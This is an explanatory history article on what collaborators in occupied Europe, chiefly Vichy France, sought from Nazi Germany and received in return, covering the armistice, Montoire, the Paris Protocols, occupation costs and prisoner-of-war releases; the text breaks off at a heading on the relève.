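# What collaborators in occupied Europe received from Nazi Germany in return

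## Who bargained with Nazi Germany, and what did each side want?

Between 1939 and 1945 Nazi Germany conquered or dominated most of Europe, and nearly everywhere it found people willing to help. Some led governments, others led small fascist or separatist parties, and many did business with the Germans or joined a police force. Historians call this help collaboration. The word took on its present meaning in October 1940, when Marshal Philippe Pétain, the head of the French government, met Adolf Hitler at Montoire and then told the French that he accepted collaboration with Germany. Collaboration extended well beyond the countries under German occupation. EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, counts the governments of Finland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria among those that collaborated, as well as, to varying degrees, those of neutral Switzerland, Sweden and Portugal.

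Most collaborators expected something in return, such as the release of prisoners of war, a peace treaty, political office, independence, land, money or safety. Whether Germany ever agreed to provide it is a separate question from whether they received it.

### Forms of German rule

International law distinguished annexing a territory from occupying it. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, an occupying army had to keep order under the country's existing laws. EHNE's *Occupation regimes and logic* notes that practice still varied enormously in the Second World War, and the form of rule strongly influenced what a local politician could ask for.

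Annexation left the least room for bargaining. Germany annexed western Poland in the autumn of 1939, and no Polish authority remained there to bargain with. It put central Poland under Hans Frank, a German governor who reported directly to Hitler, and allowed no Polish government there either. It also annexed the French border region of Alsace-Moselle in practice, without a treaty.

In other countries Germany kept local officials in their posts and put Germans in charge of them. Belgium had a military administration, run by the German army. The Netherlands and Norway each had a Reichskommissar, a German civilian governor who answered directly to Hitler. All three countries' governments had refused to deal with Germany and gone into exile, and local parties hoped to take their place.

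A satellite state was formally independent, with its own government and army, but was under German protection and influence. Slovakia is the standard example. This independence had some real value, but it could end quickly. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Rule in Occupied Europe* lists Slovakia and Hungary among the territories that German forces occupied between 1942 and 1944.

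France fits none of these types. Its government stayed in the country, signed an armistice on 22 June 1940 and kept more to bargain with than any other defeated country. German troops occupied three-fifths of the territory, including Paris, the Atlantic and Channel coasts and the main industrial centres. The rest, the "free zone", stayed unoccupied until November 1942. Pétain's government was based there in the town of Vichy, which gave the regime its name. The government also had authority in the occupied zone, where its laws needed German approval.

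The position in 1942, for the territories that matter most in what follows:

| Territory | Form of German rule | Main collaborators |
|---|---|---|
| Western Poland | Annexation | None; Germany sought no Polish partner |
| Bohemia and Moravia | "Protectorate" under a German Reich Protector | The Czech government under President Emil Hácha |
| Norway | Reichskommissar | Vidkun Quisling and his party, Nasjonal Samling (NS) |
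| Netherlands | Reichskommissar | Anton Mussert and his party, the NSB |
| Belgium and northern France | Military administration | The Flemish nationalist VNV, its SS-backed rival DeVlag, and the French-speaking Rex movement |
| Rest of France | Armistice; north occupied, south free until November 1942 | The Vichy government; fascist parties in Paris |
| Slovakia | Satellite state | President Jozef Tiso's government |
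| Croatia | Satellite state | Ante Pavelić and his Ustaša movement |
| Ukraine | Divided between Frank's territory, a Reichskommissar and the army | Nationalist groups, local police and officials; no Ukrainian government |

Unlike France, Ukraine had no government of its own, not even a puppet one. UCRDC's *Between Hitler and Stalin*, a Ukrainian-Canadian account of the occupation, attributes this to Hitler's plan to settle Germans on the land. The occupiers also barred Ukrainians from higher administrative posts.

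### State collaborators and collaborationists

In 1968 the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann distinguished between state collaboration and collaborationism, and most historians of wartime France still use this distinction. In state collaboration, a government cooperates with the occupier to serve what it believes is the state's interest. Collaborationists help Germany because they share its ideology and want it to win. Lemmes (2008), in *Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944*, describes state collaboration as a strategic choice of the presumed lesser evil, made in the belief that Germany had already won the war.

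Summaries of Hoffmann differ on how voluntary collaboration has to be. In EHNE's summary, state collaboration includes involuntary cooperation. Lemmes uses the word "collaboration" only for conduct that people at least partly chose and that went beyond what they needed to survive alongside an occupier. The narrower definition is better for studying bargains, because bargaining requires some freedom to refuse.

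The two groups are hard to separate in practice. Vichy used the defeat to abolish parliamentary democracy and build an authoritarian regime, and it shared the Germans' anticommunism and antisemitism, so it never acted purely for reasons of state. The party leaders in Paris, such as Jacques Doriot and Marcel Déat, were pursuing careers as well as beliefs, and most collaborationists there considered themselves followers of Pétain even while they attacked his ministers. Lemmes quotes the historian Philippe Burrin, who saw the two groups as branches of the same tree. The collaborationists had less influence, however. Their groups in France had perhaps 150,000 members at their peak in 1942, and most of the population distrusted them.

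Hoffmann drew his distinction for France, and it fits some other countries less well. Breton, Flemish and Ukrainian nationalists had no state of their own whose interests they could claim to protect. Many of them shared some Nazi ideas, but they wanted a German victory largely because they thought it would bring them a state or self-rule.

Governments asked for things a state needs: secure borders, the return of prisoners, lower occupation costs, and a treaty. Some also wanted to undo the border changes made after 1918, and the Balkan states wanted protection from the Soviet Union. Party leaders asked for power in their own countries.

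Nearly all of them also counted on a place in the "new Europe", the order Germany was expected to build after its victory. Vichy hoped to be a junior partner in it. The phrase was everywhere in propaganda, but no binding text ever defined it, and this vagueness was useful to Berlin. According to a Nuremberg trial transcript published by Harvard Law School, the prosecution read from *Working for Europe*, a Nazi Party book about the morale of foreign workers, with a preface by Fritz Sauckel, the official in charge of foreign labour. By the time the book appeared, Germany had brought millions of these workers into the Reich by force.

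### What Germany needed, and who spoke for it

Germany's aims were more concrete than those of its partners. According to Lemmes, it wanted to weaken France permanently, keep order there with as few of its own personnel as possible, and extract as much as it could for the war. Across Europe it wanted food, labour and factory output. After invading the Soviet Union in June 1941, it demanded more from its partners and began to ask for soldiers too.

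The French figures suggest that Germany gained more from France's industry than from its soldiers. In 1943 France supplied 40 per cent of the war material that occupied countries produced on German orders, and just before the Allied landings in June 1944 about a third of French industrial production was going to Germany. Some 13,400 men volunteered for the French legion against Bolshevism, of whom Germany accepted 5,800, and only about 12,000 Frenchmen fought in German combat units in total. Lemmes argues that force alone could not have secured this industrial output, because it depended on willing managers, engineers and officials. If he is right, Germany had a reason to bargain, though it also had easy ways to avoid paying. One was clearing, in which countries offset deliveries against each other in their accounts instead of paying cash. Berlin had presented clearing as an escape from the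 debt crisis, but it became a way to take goods on credit.

Germany also preferred to bargain with established elites. As long as they kept order and met its demands, it had little use for local fascists, who had neither a civil service nor much public support. In France, Vichy had an administration, the resources of the free zone, a colonial empire to defend against the Allies, and Pétain's popularity. The collaborationist parties in Paris were useful mainly as a threat. When Pétain dismissed his pro-German chief minister, Pierre Laval, in December 1940, the German ambassador in Paris, Otto Abetz, began to build up these parties to put pressure on Vichy, and Germany paid for their newspapers.

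A collaborator rarely dealt with "Germany" as such. He dealt with one of several bodies, whose aims differed:

- Hitler decided the questions that mattered most, such as peace terms and independence, and he wanted dependants. Lemmes finds that he never intended a real partnership with France. For the Czechs he had chosen complete Germanisation by October 1940, according to a top-secret report by Lieutenant General Friderici that *NT Vol XXXVII*, a volume of the Nuremberg trial documents, reproduces. On 16 July 1941, less than four weeks into the Soviet campaign, he told a conference that the National Socialists had no intention of ever leaving the occupied countries; the Nuremberg judgment on Hermann Göring, which the French history site PHDN reprints, records the remark.
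- The Foreign Office wanted compliant governments that it could manage through diplomats. Abetz in Paris was one such manager and Edmund Veesenmayer, in south-eastern Europe, another. It also pressed foreign governments to bring their measures against Jews into line with Germany's.
- The army wanted quiet behind the front, secure coasts and supplies. In France it left repression to the German security police and political questions to Abetz.
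- The SS, under Heinrich Himmler, wanted control of the police, the deportation of the Jews and recruits for its own divisions. It also planned a Greater Germanic Reich, which would absorb the "Germanic" peoples, among them Norwegians, Dutch and Flemings.
- Alfred Rosenberg's ministry for the occupied East wanted to break up the Soviet Union along national lines, which made it the most receptive address for non-Russian nationalists. It never controlled enough to be a reliable one. In January 1944 Rosenberg was still asking for the economic administration of his own territories, which a separate staff set up by Göring ran. The reply, in another of the transcripts at Harvard Law School, advised waiting, because the Reichskommissariat Ukraine had become almost entirely army territory.
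- The Reichskommissars, Josef Terboven in Norway and Arthur Seyss-Inquart in the Netherlands, wanted to govern without competitors, and a local leader with a claim to head a government was a competitor.

Encouragement from any one of these bodies did not bind the others, and it did not bind Hitler.

### The victims of the exchange

Much of what collaborators supplied came at the expense of third parties, most gravely in the deportation of the Jews. According to a chronology on PHDN, SS officers in France negotiated with René Bousquet, the head of the French police, in the summer of 1942. At the end of June they agreed that the SS would receive 22,000 Jews from the occupied zone and Jews from the southern zone whom the French considered undesirable. On 4 July Vichy agreed that the deportation of stateless Jews from both zones would start on 13 July. Laval, by then back in office, would have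 preferred the Germans to make the arrests in the occupied zone, but French police were to arrest the foreign Jews. More than 70,000 Jews deported from France died, most of them foreigners. According to EHNE, a crime on the European scale of the Holocaust was possible only with help from collaborating governments and individuals.

Collaboration also had non-Jewish victims. French police and later the Milice, a paramilitary force that Laval founded in January 1943, hunted communists and resistance members, often together with German units. Governments that agreed to supply Germany with workers sent people there against their will.

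Some of this help was not part of a bargain. From the autumn of 1940, Vichy passed repressive laws on its own initiative against Jews, communists, foreigners and Freemasons. When a regime persecuted people because it wanted to, Germany benefited without having to offer anything in return.

### Promise, assurance and hope

Judging whether Germany kept its side of a bargain requires knowing, in each case, what the collaborator sought, what Germany committed to, what it delivered, and when. A concession that was valuable in 1940 could be almost worthless by 1944. Germany's commitments also need to be separated from collaborators' expectations, because collaborators had strong reason to present their expectations as German promises, especially when defending themselves after the war. Germany's dealings with Vichy include examples of each degree of commitment.

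A promise here means a signed undertaking. In Article 8 of the armistice, reproduced in WW2DB's *Franco-German Armistice*, the German government "solemnly declares" that it does not intend to use the French fleet for its own war purposes, except for coastal guard duty and minesweeping. It adds that it will make no demands on the fleet at the peace. The American ambassador in London, Joseph Kennedy, cabled the substance of the pledge on wartime use to Washington while the agreement was still a draft (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*). This is about as firm as German commitments to a defeated country became, although Germany declared only what it intended.

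An assurance is encouragement given either orally or in loose written terms. When German troops marched into the free zone in November 1942, Hitler, in *Chancellor Adolf Hitler's Letter to Marshal Petain Announcing Complete German Occupation*, gave Pétain his "assurance" that he would withdraw them behind the old demarcation line as soon as the situation in the Mediterranean no longer endangered German interests. The troops stayed until the Allies drove them out in 1944. But it is hard to say when Hitler broke his word, because the letter set no date and he alone would judge whether the condition had been met.

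A hope here means an expectation that Germany never endorsed. In the summer of 1940, many French people assumed that the prisoners of war would soon be home, although Article 20 of the armistice, as the Armistice Museum (2018) summarises it, said they were to remain in Germany. Article 24 kept the armistice in force until a peace treaty was signed, but set no deadline for Germany to sign one. A Vichy minister who counted on an early treaty and the prisoners' return was therefore guessing about German intentions.

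A disappointed hope is therefore different from a broken promise, and some of collaborators' best-known grievances concern disappointed hopes. Germany still acted in bad faith. Lemmes shows that Hitler encouraged Vichy's hopes of partnership, which he could do without signing anything, and had no intention of fulfilling them. He used the resulting French eagerness to get demands met before he had made them.

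## Did Vichy get a peace treaty or better terms for France?

Vichy never got a peace treaty, and the armistice of June 1940 remained the formal basis of Franco-German relations until the liberation. Vichy won some relief from the armistice terms, most of it in May 1941, but Germany reversed the most valuable concession nineteen months later.

### The armistice as a stopgap

Pétain's ministers accepted the armistice believing that Britain would give up within weeks and that a peace conference would follow. On that assumption, some of the armistice's clauses looked tolerable. In Article III, as WW2DB reproduces it, Germany declared it intended to limit the occupation of the west coast to what was absolutely necessary once the fighting with England was over. The same article allowed the French government to move to Paris and guaranteed it "every necessary alleviation" for governing from there.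 But Britain fought on, and France lived under the armistice terms for four years.

The heaviest burdens were the captivity of the prisoners, the demarcation line and the occupation costs. The line ran from the Swiss border near Geneva to a point east of Tours and then south to Spain. German troops controlled the crossings, so they could hold up people, goods and mail whenever Berlin wanted to pressure Vichy. Article XVII also forbade the French to move provisions or valuables out of the occupied zone.

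Article XVIII obliged France to pay for the upkeep of the occupation troops but named no sum. Later in 1940, the Germans set it at 20 million Reichsmarks, or 400 million francs, a day. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) finds that this was far more than the occupation cost. Germany had also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by at least half, so each mark bought more French goods than it should have. When the French delegates protested, Hans Hemmen, who led the German economic delegation, recalled the reparations that the Treaty of Versailles had imposed on Germany.

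### Montoire, October 1940

Hitler met Laval at Montoire railway station on 22 October 1940 and Pétain two days later. Pétain later said that Hitler had offered him collaboration, but French records show that Vichy had been seeking such a meeting since late summer.

Hitler wanted help against Britain. According to a Dutch chronicle, DBNL's *Pétain houdt de boot af*, he asked for French troops in Africa and French submarines to attack British territory and the British fleet. He told Pétain that France would have to pay reparations in any case, but could have a share of the spoils once Britain was beaten. Laval had offered political cooperation, but not a declaration of war. Pétain pleaded that his country was exhausted, asked for the prisoners back, and agreed to cooperate in principle.

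Nothing more definite came of the meeting. According to a British minister's statement to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1940), Vichy's communiqué reported a general discussion, in particular of the means of reconstructing peace. Sumption (2010), in *Poisonous relations*, quotes a stronger sentence, in which France and the Axis powers declare a common interest in the early defeat of England. The sentence, which seems to come from a confidential protocol drafted around the time of the meeting, committed Germany to nothing that France had asked for.

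In a broadcast on 30 October, Pétain said that he had accepted the principle of collaboration and that the details would be discussed later, according to the extract in Le Web pédagogique's *La France dans la 2e GM II* (2020), a French teaching document. Another extract, in *Le régime de Vichy*, by treynaud26, contains his list of what might follow "in the near future": a better lot for the prisoners, lower occupation costs, a more flexible demarcation line, and easier administration and food supply. He put all of these in the conditional, and he announced the policy before Germany had agreed to any of them.

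*Pivoting between Alignments* (Varley 2023) shows that Laval and the foreign minister, Paul Baudouin, also tried to move Vichy closer to Italy between July and December 1940. Laval repeatedly told Italian officials that he wanted a partnership with Italy to counter Germany, according to a post on Cambridge University Press's blog. But Italy's own claims on French territory drove Vichy back towards Germany.

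### Lorraine and the fall of Laval

In the summer of 1940, Hitler began to absorb Alsace and the Moselle, the German-claimed part of Lorraine, by putting them under the Nazi Party chiefs of the neighbouring German regions. The armistice gave him no right to do so. Occhino and colleagues list the loss of Alsace's two departments and the Moselle among the armistice terms, but the text does not cede them. Article II describes everything north and west of the demarcation line as French state territory that German troops would occupy, with no exception for Alsace or the Moselle.

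The Montoire meeting did not slow the annexation. About three weeks later, in mid-November, the German authorities in the Moselle expelled tens of thousands of French-speaking inhabitants by train to the free zone. Vichy protested without result. The timing was humiliating for Pétain, who had just told the French that he was collaborating to preserve the country's unity.

In the autumn of 1940, Laval let Germany have the French stake in the Bor copper mines in Yugoslavia and gold that the Belgian central bank had entrusted to France. He hoped this goodwill would lead to German concessions later. Several of his colleagues thought he was giving away France's few assets for nothing, and resented how much he negotiated alone. Pétain dismissed him on 13 December and had him arrested.

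Abetz treated this as an affront to Germany. He drove to Vichy with an armed escort, obtained Laval's release and took him back to Paris. Although Vichy had kept the right to choose its own ministers, the Germans then refused to deal with Laval's successor, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, and restricted traffic over the demarcation line. Admiral François Darlan, the commander of the navy, replaced Flandin in February 1941.

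### The Paris Protocols, May 1941

In the spring of 1941 Germany urgently needed access to Syria, which France ruled. A government hostile to Britain had taken power in Iraq, and German aircraft could reach it only by landing in Syria. Darlan agreed to let them in. On 11 May he met Hitler, who told him that Germany would match French concessions with its own. Darlan justified his policy as a matter of national survival, saying in a statement quoted in Defense Media Network's *The Failure of Collaboration* that after such a defeat he saw no other way to protect France's interests.

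Darlan and Abetz signed the Paris Protocols at the end of May. These agreements came closer to an itemised bargain than any of Vichy's other dealings with Germany.

| Concession | Given by | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Airfields, ports and stored weapons in Syria, to support the Iraqis | France | France delivered most of this in May 1941, some of it before signing |
| The port of Bizerte in Tunisia and a supply route to Rommel's army in Libya | France | Vichy withheld it, and later granted Italy part of it |
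| Submarine facilities at Dakar in West Africa | France | Vichy never granted them |
| Occupation costs cut from 20 to 15 million Reichsmarks a day | Germany | Germany cut them in May 1941, then raised them to 25 million in December 1942 |
| Release of some 6,800 skilled workers and specialists from the prison camps | Germany | Germany released them, by the usual accounts |
| Easier movement across the demarcation line | Germany | Germany relaxed the rules but kept control of the crossings |

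Another protocol dealt with how Vichy might justify itself if it ended up at war with Britain and the United States. Darlan wanted political concessions large enough to make such a war acceptable to the French, but Germany did not specify any.

The protocols never came into force as a whole, although both sides had already carried out parts of them. General Maxime Weygand, who governed French North Africa for Vichy, opposed giving Germany the African bases. At the start of June the government decided to offer the bases only in return for sweeping political concessions. Hitler was about to invade the Soviet Union and did not take up the offer. Germany withheld the political concessions, but Vichy also withheld Bizerte and Dakar, the two bases that mattered most for the war in Africa, so the protocols did not fail simply because Germany broke a promise.

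The exchange that did take place was a poor one for France. The Iraqi revolt collapsed at the end of May, before French help could make much difference. British and Free French forces invaded Syria on 8 June, largely because German aircraft had been using it. After five weeks of fighting, Vichy's troops signed the convention of 14 July 1941, whose text the HyperWar Foundation reproduces, and France lost control of the territory.

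Germany had conceded little in the protocols, and much of that repeated what it had promised three weeks earlier. *New Agreement*, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, shows that the press was reporting the cut in occupation costs by 8 May. According to Occhino and colleagues, Germany could afford the cut because it had been unable to spend all the money it was receiving, which was piling up in its account at the Bank of France. French protests also contributed to the cut, as did a French offer of shares in Polish and Balkan companies that Germany wanted.

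### From the summer of 1941 to Saint-Florentin

Pétain was openly impatient in a broadcast on 12 August 1941, published in English as *Marshal Petain's Address to the French People*. He told the French that the armistice "could only be provisional" and was becoming harder to bear the longer it lasted. He said collaboration had "not yet been able to bear all its fruits", and asked for patience because Germany was absorbed by gigantic tasks in the east. He also said France could be governed properly only from Paris, and he would not return there until he was offered certain facilities. Article III of the armistice had guaranteed such facilities fourteen months earlier, so either Germany was withholding them or Pétain did not trust its guarantee.

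In autumn 1941 the Germans demanded the removal of Weygand, the main obstacle to their plans in North Africa. In February he had concluded an economic agreement with the American diplomat Robert Murphy (listed in the US State Department's collection of diplomatic documents, *France*). Pétain dismissed him in November, and Vichy gave up one of its few independent links with Washington without a German commitment in return.

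Pétain hoped to get something in return when he and Darlan met Hermann Göring at Saint-Florentin, in Burgundy, on 1 December 1941. He brought a written list of French grievances and requests. Göring wanted French help for Rommel through Tunisia. By French accounts, Göring refused to accept the list and asked Pétain which country had won the war. Pétain is said to have replied that collaboration meant dealing as equals. The exact words come from participants with reputations to protect, but nobody claims that Göring conceded anything of substance.

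The historian Iskander Magadeev thinks that by this month Pétain's circle had based its policy on outdated hopes for an early compromise peace, with France as mediator between the warring powers. Germany was now in a long war in the Soviet Union, would soon be at war with the United States, and had no general settlement to offer.

Abetz tried again after seeing Hitler on 5 January 1942, letting French ministers believe that a generous peace might follow if France entered the war on Germany's side. This went well beyond anything Hitler had authorised, and nothing came of it. After Laval returned to office in April 1942, he obtained the relève, the exchange of workers for prisoners, but no change in the political terms.

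### November 1942 and the bill

American and British troops landed in French North Africa on 8 November 1942. Three days later the German army crossed the demarcation line and occupied the free zone. It soon disbanded the small army that the armistice had left to France. On 27 November German troops entered the naval base at Toulon to seize the fleet, and French crews sank their own ships, so we cannot know whether Germany would have kept its armistice pledge about the fleet. By then North Africa, the most important part of Vichy's empire, was already passing to the Allies.

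Germany did not cancel the armistice. It raised the price instead. From 15 December 1942 France owed 25 million Reichsmarks, or 500 million francs, a day. Occhino and colleagues give the yearly totals:

| Year | Daily charge (million francs) | Paid to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 (from June) | 400 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 400, then 300 from May | 144.3 | 36.8% |
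| 1942 | 300, then 500 from 15 December | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 500 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (to the liberation) | 500 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Judging by these figures, the concession of May 1941 may have been worth little, because lowering the daily charge did not lower what France handed over in any year. At the reduced rate, France owed roughly 110 billion francs in 1942, but the Germans took 156.7 billion, drawing on unspent money from earlier months. The totals also include exports to Germany that Germany had not paid for.

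After adjusting for inflation, Occhino and colleagues put the total at 111 per cent of France's 1939 GDP. Germany had paid 83 per cent of a year's GDP in reparations after the First World War, over a longer period and with the help of foreign loans on which it later defaulted. Vichy could not borrow abroad, so it printed money, raised taxes and pressed banks and savers into buying government bonds.

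France also lost money on unpaid exports. By the end of 1943, Germany owed France 118.8 billion francs under the clearing system. That December, Pierre Cathala, Vichy's finance minister, still maintained that Germany would one day repay this debt.

### Hitler's intentions

Before the 1960s, many accounts held that Germany had demanded collaboration and that Vichy had tried to limit it. Eberhard Jäckel challenged this in *Frankreich in Hitlers Europa* (1966). Working from German records, he concluded, as Lemmes does, that Hitler never intended a real partnership.

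Robert Paxton's *Vichy France* (1972) completed the reversal by arguing that collaboration was "a French proposal that Hitler ultimately rejected", as quoted in the German essay *Vor und nach Paxton*. Paxton showed that Vichy repeatedly took the initiative. A University of Sydney review of the book, *Robert O. Paxton, ‘Vichy France’* (2014), cites Vichy's offers to surrender arms, hand over information and bomb Gibraltar. Germany was largely indifferent to such offers for about the first two years.

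The strongest evidence of Hitler's intentions is Directive No. 19, which he issued in secret on 10 December 1940, less than seven weeks after Montoire. It ordered the army to prepare to occupy the free zone and secure the French fleet if the French colonies went over to the enemy. Pétain did not dismiss Laval until three days later, so the order cannot have been a reaction to the dismissal. It was a contingency plan, and a government can prepare for a partner's defection without wanting it. But Hitler's refusal to discuss a treaty did not depend on French behaviour. According to Occhino and colleagues, he insisted that he would consider one only after the war.

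He also had a practical reason to leave the terms open. Italy claimed Nice, Corsica and Tunisia, and Spain wanted French Morocco. General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, wrote in his diary in early October 1940 that only a fraud on a grand scale could reconcile French, Italian and Spanish interests in Africa. A treaty generous to France would have alienated Italy and Spain, and one that satisfied them might have driven the French colonies to join the Allies.

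Abetz made this refusal harder for the French to see. He had a French wife, had spent years promoting Franco-German friendship, and later claimed that Berlin had thought him too fond of France. But Barbara Lambauer's biography, *Otto Abetz et les Français* (2001), describes a man who wanted France to be cooperative but divided and dependent, and who played its factions against each other. He was also deeply involved in the persecution of the Jews, and in July 1942 he supported the deportation of 40,000 Jews from France to Auschwitz. His encouragement still misled Vichy, because its ministers saw him more often than any other German.

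### What Vichy kept until November 1942

Defenders of Vichy argue instead that it should be judged against what Germany might otherwise have done to France. Atkin's *Collaboration* describes their argument that Pétain was a "shield" who spared the French the fate of Poland. In some versions, he was also playing a double game, in secret contact with Britain.

Until November 1942 France kept its own government, an army of 100,000 men, a fleet, and most of its empire. The United States, Canada and some thirty other countries had diplomatic missions at Vichy. France also retained some real sovereignty. Its counter-intelligence arrested about 2,000 German spies between 1940 and 1942 and executed several dozen, according to a Reviews in History article about a book by the historian Simon Kitson.

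But France had obtained nearly all of this in the armistice, four months before Montoire, and Germany had granted it for its own reasons. Hitler wanted to keep the French fleet and colonies out of British hands, and he could not seize most of them himself. Occupying the whole country would also have taken troops that he needed elsewhere. Those reasons disappeared once the Allies landed in North Africa, and he occupied the free zone within three days, despite two years of collaboration. The comparison with Poland is also weak, because Hitler planned to destroy the Polish nation but not the French one.

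The economic evidence is more favourable to Vichy than its critics usually allow. Occhino and colleagues cite a study by the political scientist Peter Liberman, who found that Germany extracted a larger share of income from the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway, whose governments had all gone into exile, than from France. This is consistent with the belief of Yves Bouthillier, Vichy's first finance minister, that an accommodating French government would be less onerous than direct German rule, but it does not prove it, since the four economies differed in other ways. France still supplied about half of everything Germany took from occupied western Europe, and the French administration collected it. Occhino and colleagues, quoted in the Wilson Quarterly (2008), concluded that France's payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact".

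Some of the officials who paid the occupation costs believed that paying would help France after the war. Yves Bréart de Boisanger, the governor of the Bank of France, admitted that if he had considered the costs purely as a financial matter, he would soon have asked the government to stop paying. He did not, because he was convinced that France and Germany had to be reconciled and that France's interests would depend on how Europe's economy was organised after the war.

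## How many prisoners of war did Vichy get back?

Germany released roughly 700,000 of the about 1.8 million French soldiers it had captured in May and June 1940 before the liberation of France, mostly through piecemeal arrangements that often suited Germany too. The relève, Laval's much-advertised exchange of workers for prisoners, accounted for only about 100,000 of these releases. About a million men were still in Germany in 1945.

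### Germany's strongest lever

The captives made up about a tenth of the adult men in France. According to Chemins de mémoire's *Le retour des prisonniers de guerre en 1945*, about half were married and a quarter were fathers. Many families lost their main earner and received only a small state allowance. About a third of the prisoners were farmers, and their absence reduced the food supply of a country that also had to feed an occupying army. Vichy's propaganda presented the prisoners as martyrs whose suffering would redeem France, which put the regime under more pressure to show that it was getting them home.

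Germany was under no pressure to release its French prisoners. The armistice let it keep them until a peace treaty but obliged France to hand over its German prisoners at once, so Vichy had nobody to exchange. The French prisoners were also useful workers. The Geneva Convention of 1929 allowed a captor to put ordinary soldiers to work, though not in war production. Woehrle's *Les prisonniers de guerre français dans l'industrie de guerre du Reich (1940-1945)* (2018) reports that one Bavarian camp, Stalag XIII C, had 21,272 prisoners on its books in November 1940, of whom 20,555 were out in work detachments. Releasing a healthy man therefore meant losing a worker, and Germany needed workers more as the army called up more Germans for the eastern front.

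Pétain entrusted the prisoners' affairs to Georges Scapini, a member of parliament who had been blinded in the First World War and favoured an understanding with Germany. His letter of appointment is dated 31 July 1940, according to Archives diplomatiques' *Papiers Georges Scapini* (2012), and by late September he was an ambassador, equal in rank to Abetz. Scapini first argued that a generous release would win the French public over to collaboration. He concluded from his talks with Abetz and General Hermann Reinecke of the German high command that Germany meant to use the prisoners as a bargaining chip and would never return them all at once.

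Woehrle finds that most prisoners at first trusted Pétain to get them home and thought their own good conduct would help the negotiations. The creation of Scapini's mission strengthened this belief. Germany had not promised to release prisoners for good work, but it benefited from those who expected to earn their release that way.

### The agreement of 16 November 1940

Under the Geneva Convention, a neutral state known as the protecting power looked after each side's prisoners. Its delegates could visit any camp, talk to prisoners without witnesses, take up their complaints and see that they had a defence in court. The United States did this for the French until Scapini signed a protocol in Berlin on 16 November 1940 that transferred the role to France, whose government became responsible for monitoring Germany's conduct while Germany occupied most of the country. Scheck, in *French Colonial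 Soldiers in German Captivity during World War II*, dates the handover to 10 December.

Germany had several reasons to agree to the protocol. The United States was moving closer to Britain, and its diplomatic staff in Germany had become too small for routine inspections. Hitler also seems to have meant the protocol partly as compensation for the expulsions from the Moselle that same week. He conceded little, since it did not oblige him to release anyone. Vichy gained direct access to the camps, which it could present to the French as a sign of restored sovereignty.

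In return, Vichy gave up camp inspections by the United States, a neutral power that Germany had some reason not to offend. The International Committee of the Red Cross continued to visit the camps. The Americans would have had to give up the role a year later anyway, when they entered the war, although another neutral country could then have replaced them.

Scheck judges the Scapini mission more favourably than its origins might suggest. Historians often explain decent treatment of prisoners by reciprocity, since each side fears for its own men in enemy hands. France held no German prisoners, yet Germany largely followed international law in its treatment of French prisoners, unlike its treatment of Soviet prisoners and the Italian soldiers it interned after September 1943. Nazi racism could explain part of this difference, but not why the treatment of France's African soldiers improved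 after German troops massacred many black prisoners in June 1940. Germany kept most of the African prisoners in camps in France, and Scheck gives part of the credit for their better treatment to the mission, which insisted that the Geneva Convention covered colonial soldiers.

His example of the camp at Poitiers shows how hard it is to measure the mission's influence. Disease killed 48 prisoners there between 5 January and 3 April 1941, and none between April and July. French inspectors recorded the improvement, but a new German commander had arrived in February and begun repairing the camp before their visit on 3 April.

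The mission did not stop Germany from using French prisoners in war industry, which the Convention forbade. Woehrle reconstructed the lives of 714 prisoners who worked in the ball-bearing industry at Schweinfurt, a frequent target of Allied bombers. Vichy also agreed to a German request to put the colonial prisoners in France under French guards. Vichy wanted to look after these prisoners better and shield them from German propaganda, but the change also freed German guards for other duties.

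### Releases by category

The largest group of releases came before any of this bargaining. According to ECPAD, the French defence ministry's film and photograph archive, Germany freed about 200,000 of its 1.83 million French prisoners within weeks of capturing them because it had not prepared enough camps.

In the autumn of 1940 Germany began to send home reservists whose occupations were short-staffed in France, such as doctors, nurses, postmen and gendarmes. Agreements in early 1941 extended this to fathers of at least four minor children, the eldest brothers in large families, certain officials, and farmers and craftsmen essential to the economy. Germany also released First World War veterans after Vichy lobbied for them. One of the first trains, photographed by the French army, came through Switzerland and reached Marseille on 24 January 1941.

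In July 1941 Germany released almost all the white prisoners still in its camps in France, and in December it decided to free 10,000 North Africans, whom it had been courting with pro-Islamic propaganda. The Paris Protocols provided for the release of some 6,800 specialists, and a few French soldiers from the Dutch-speaking north were freed under a policy of releasing Flemish prisoners from Belgium.

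Germany also returned sick men throughout the war. The Convention required it to repatriate the seriously ill, and men who could not work were of no use to Germany. Some prisoners faked illnesses, and others forged papers to claim one of the listed occupations. Influential families could ask for a particular man by name, so the upper classes were over-represented among the early returns.

These releases probably brought home far more men than the relève did. About 1.6 million prisoners went to Germany and about a million were still there at the end of the war, so some 600,000 had left or died. The usual estimates are that about 100,000 returned under the relève, 70,000 escaped and 37,000 died. That leaves nearly 400,000 who returned because of sickness or under one of the category agreements. This calculation uses rounded figures and assumes that the final million includes the "transformed"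 prisoners, who had become civilian workers but remained in Germany.

Vichy could claim some credit for these releases. The 1941 categories resulted from negotiation, and releasing fathers of four helped French families more than the German war economy. But Germany also gained from having some of the other men back at work in France, because many had jobs that kept the occupied country running, and Germany was drawing heavily on French farms and factories.

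### Captivity leave and General Giraud

A release was not always final. According to ECPAD, the men freed in 1941 officially remained prisoners of war on "captivity leave" (*congé de captivité*) and had to report regularly to the nearest German military office. Because they were still legally prisoners, Germany could take political credit for sending them home and still call them back.

Germany showed in the spring of 1942 how easily it could stop the releases altogether. On 17 April General Henri Giraud, who had commanded a French army in 1940, escaped from the fortress of Königstein in Saxony and reached the free zone through Switzerland. Hitler was furious and wanted him back. Laval, who returned to office the day after the escape, and Abetz both urged Giraud to give himself up, but he refused. By the usual accounts, Germany stopped repatriating prisoners in reprisal, including men in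 categories it had already agreed to release.

Laval took over just as the existing releases were stopping. He needed a visible success to justify his return, and Germany could now demand something in return for prisoners it had earlier been willing to send home for nothing.

### The terms of the relève

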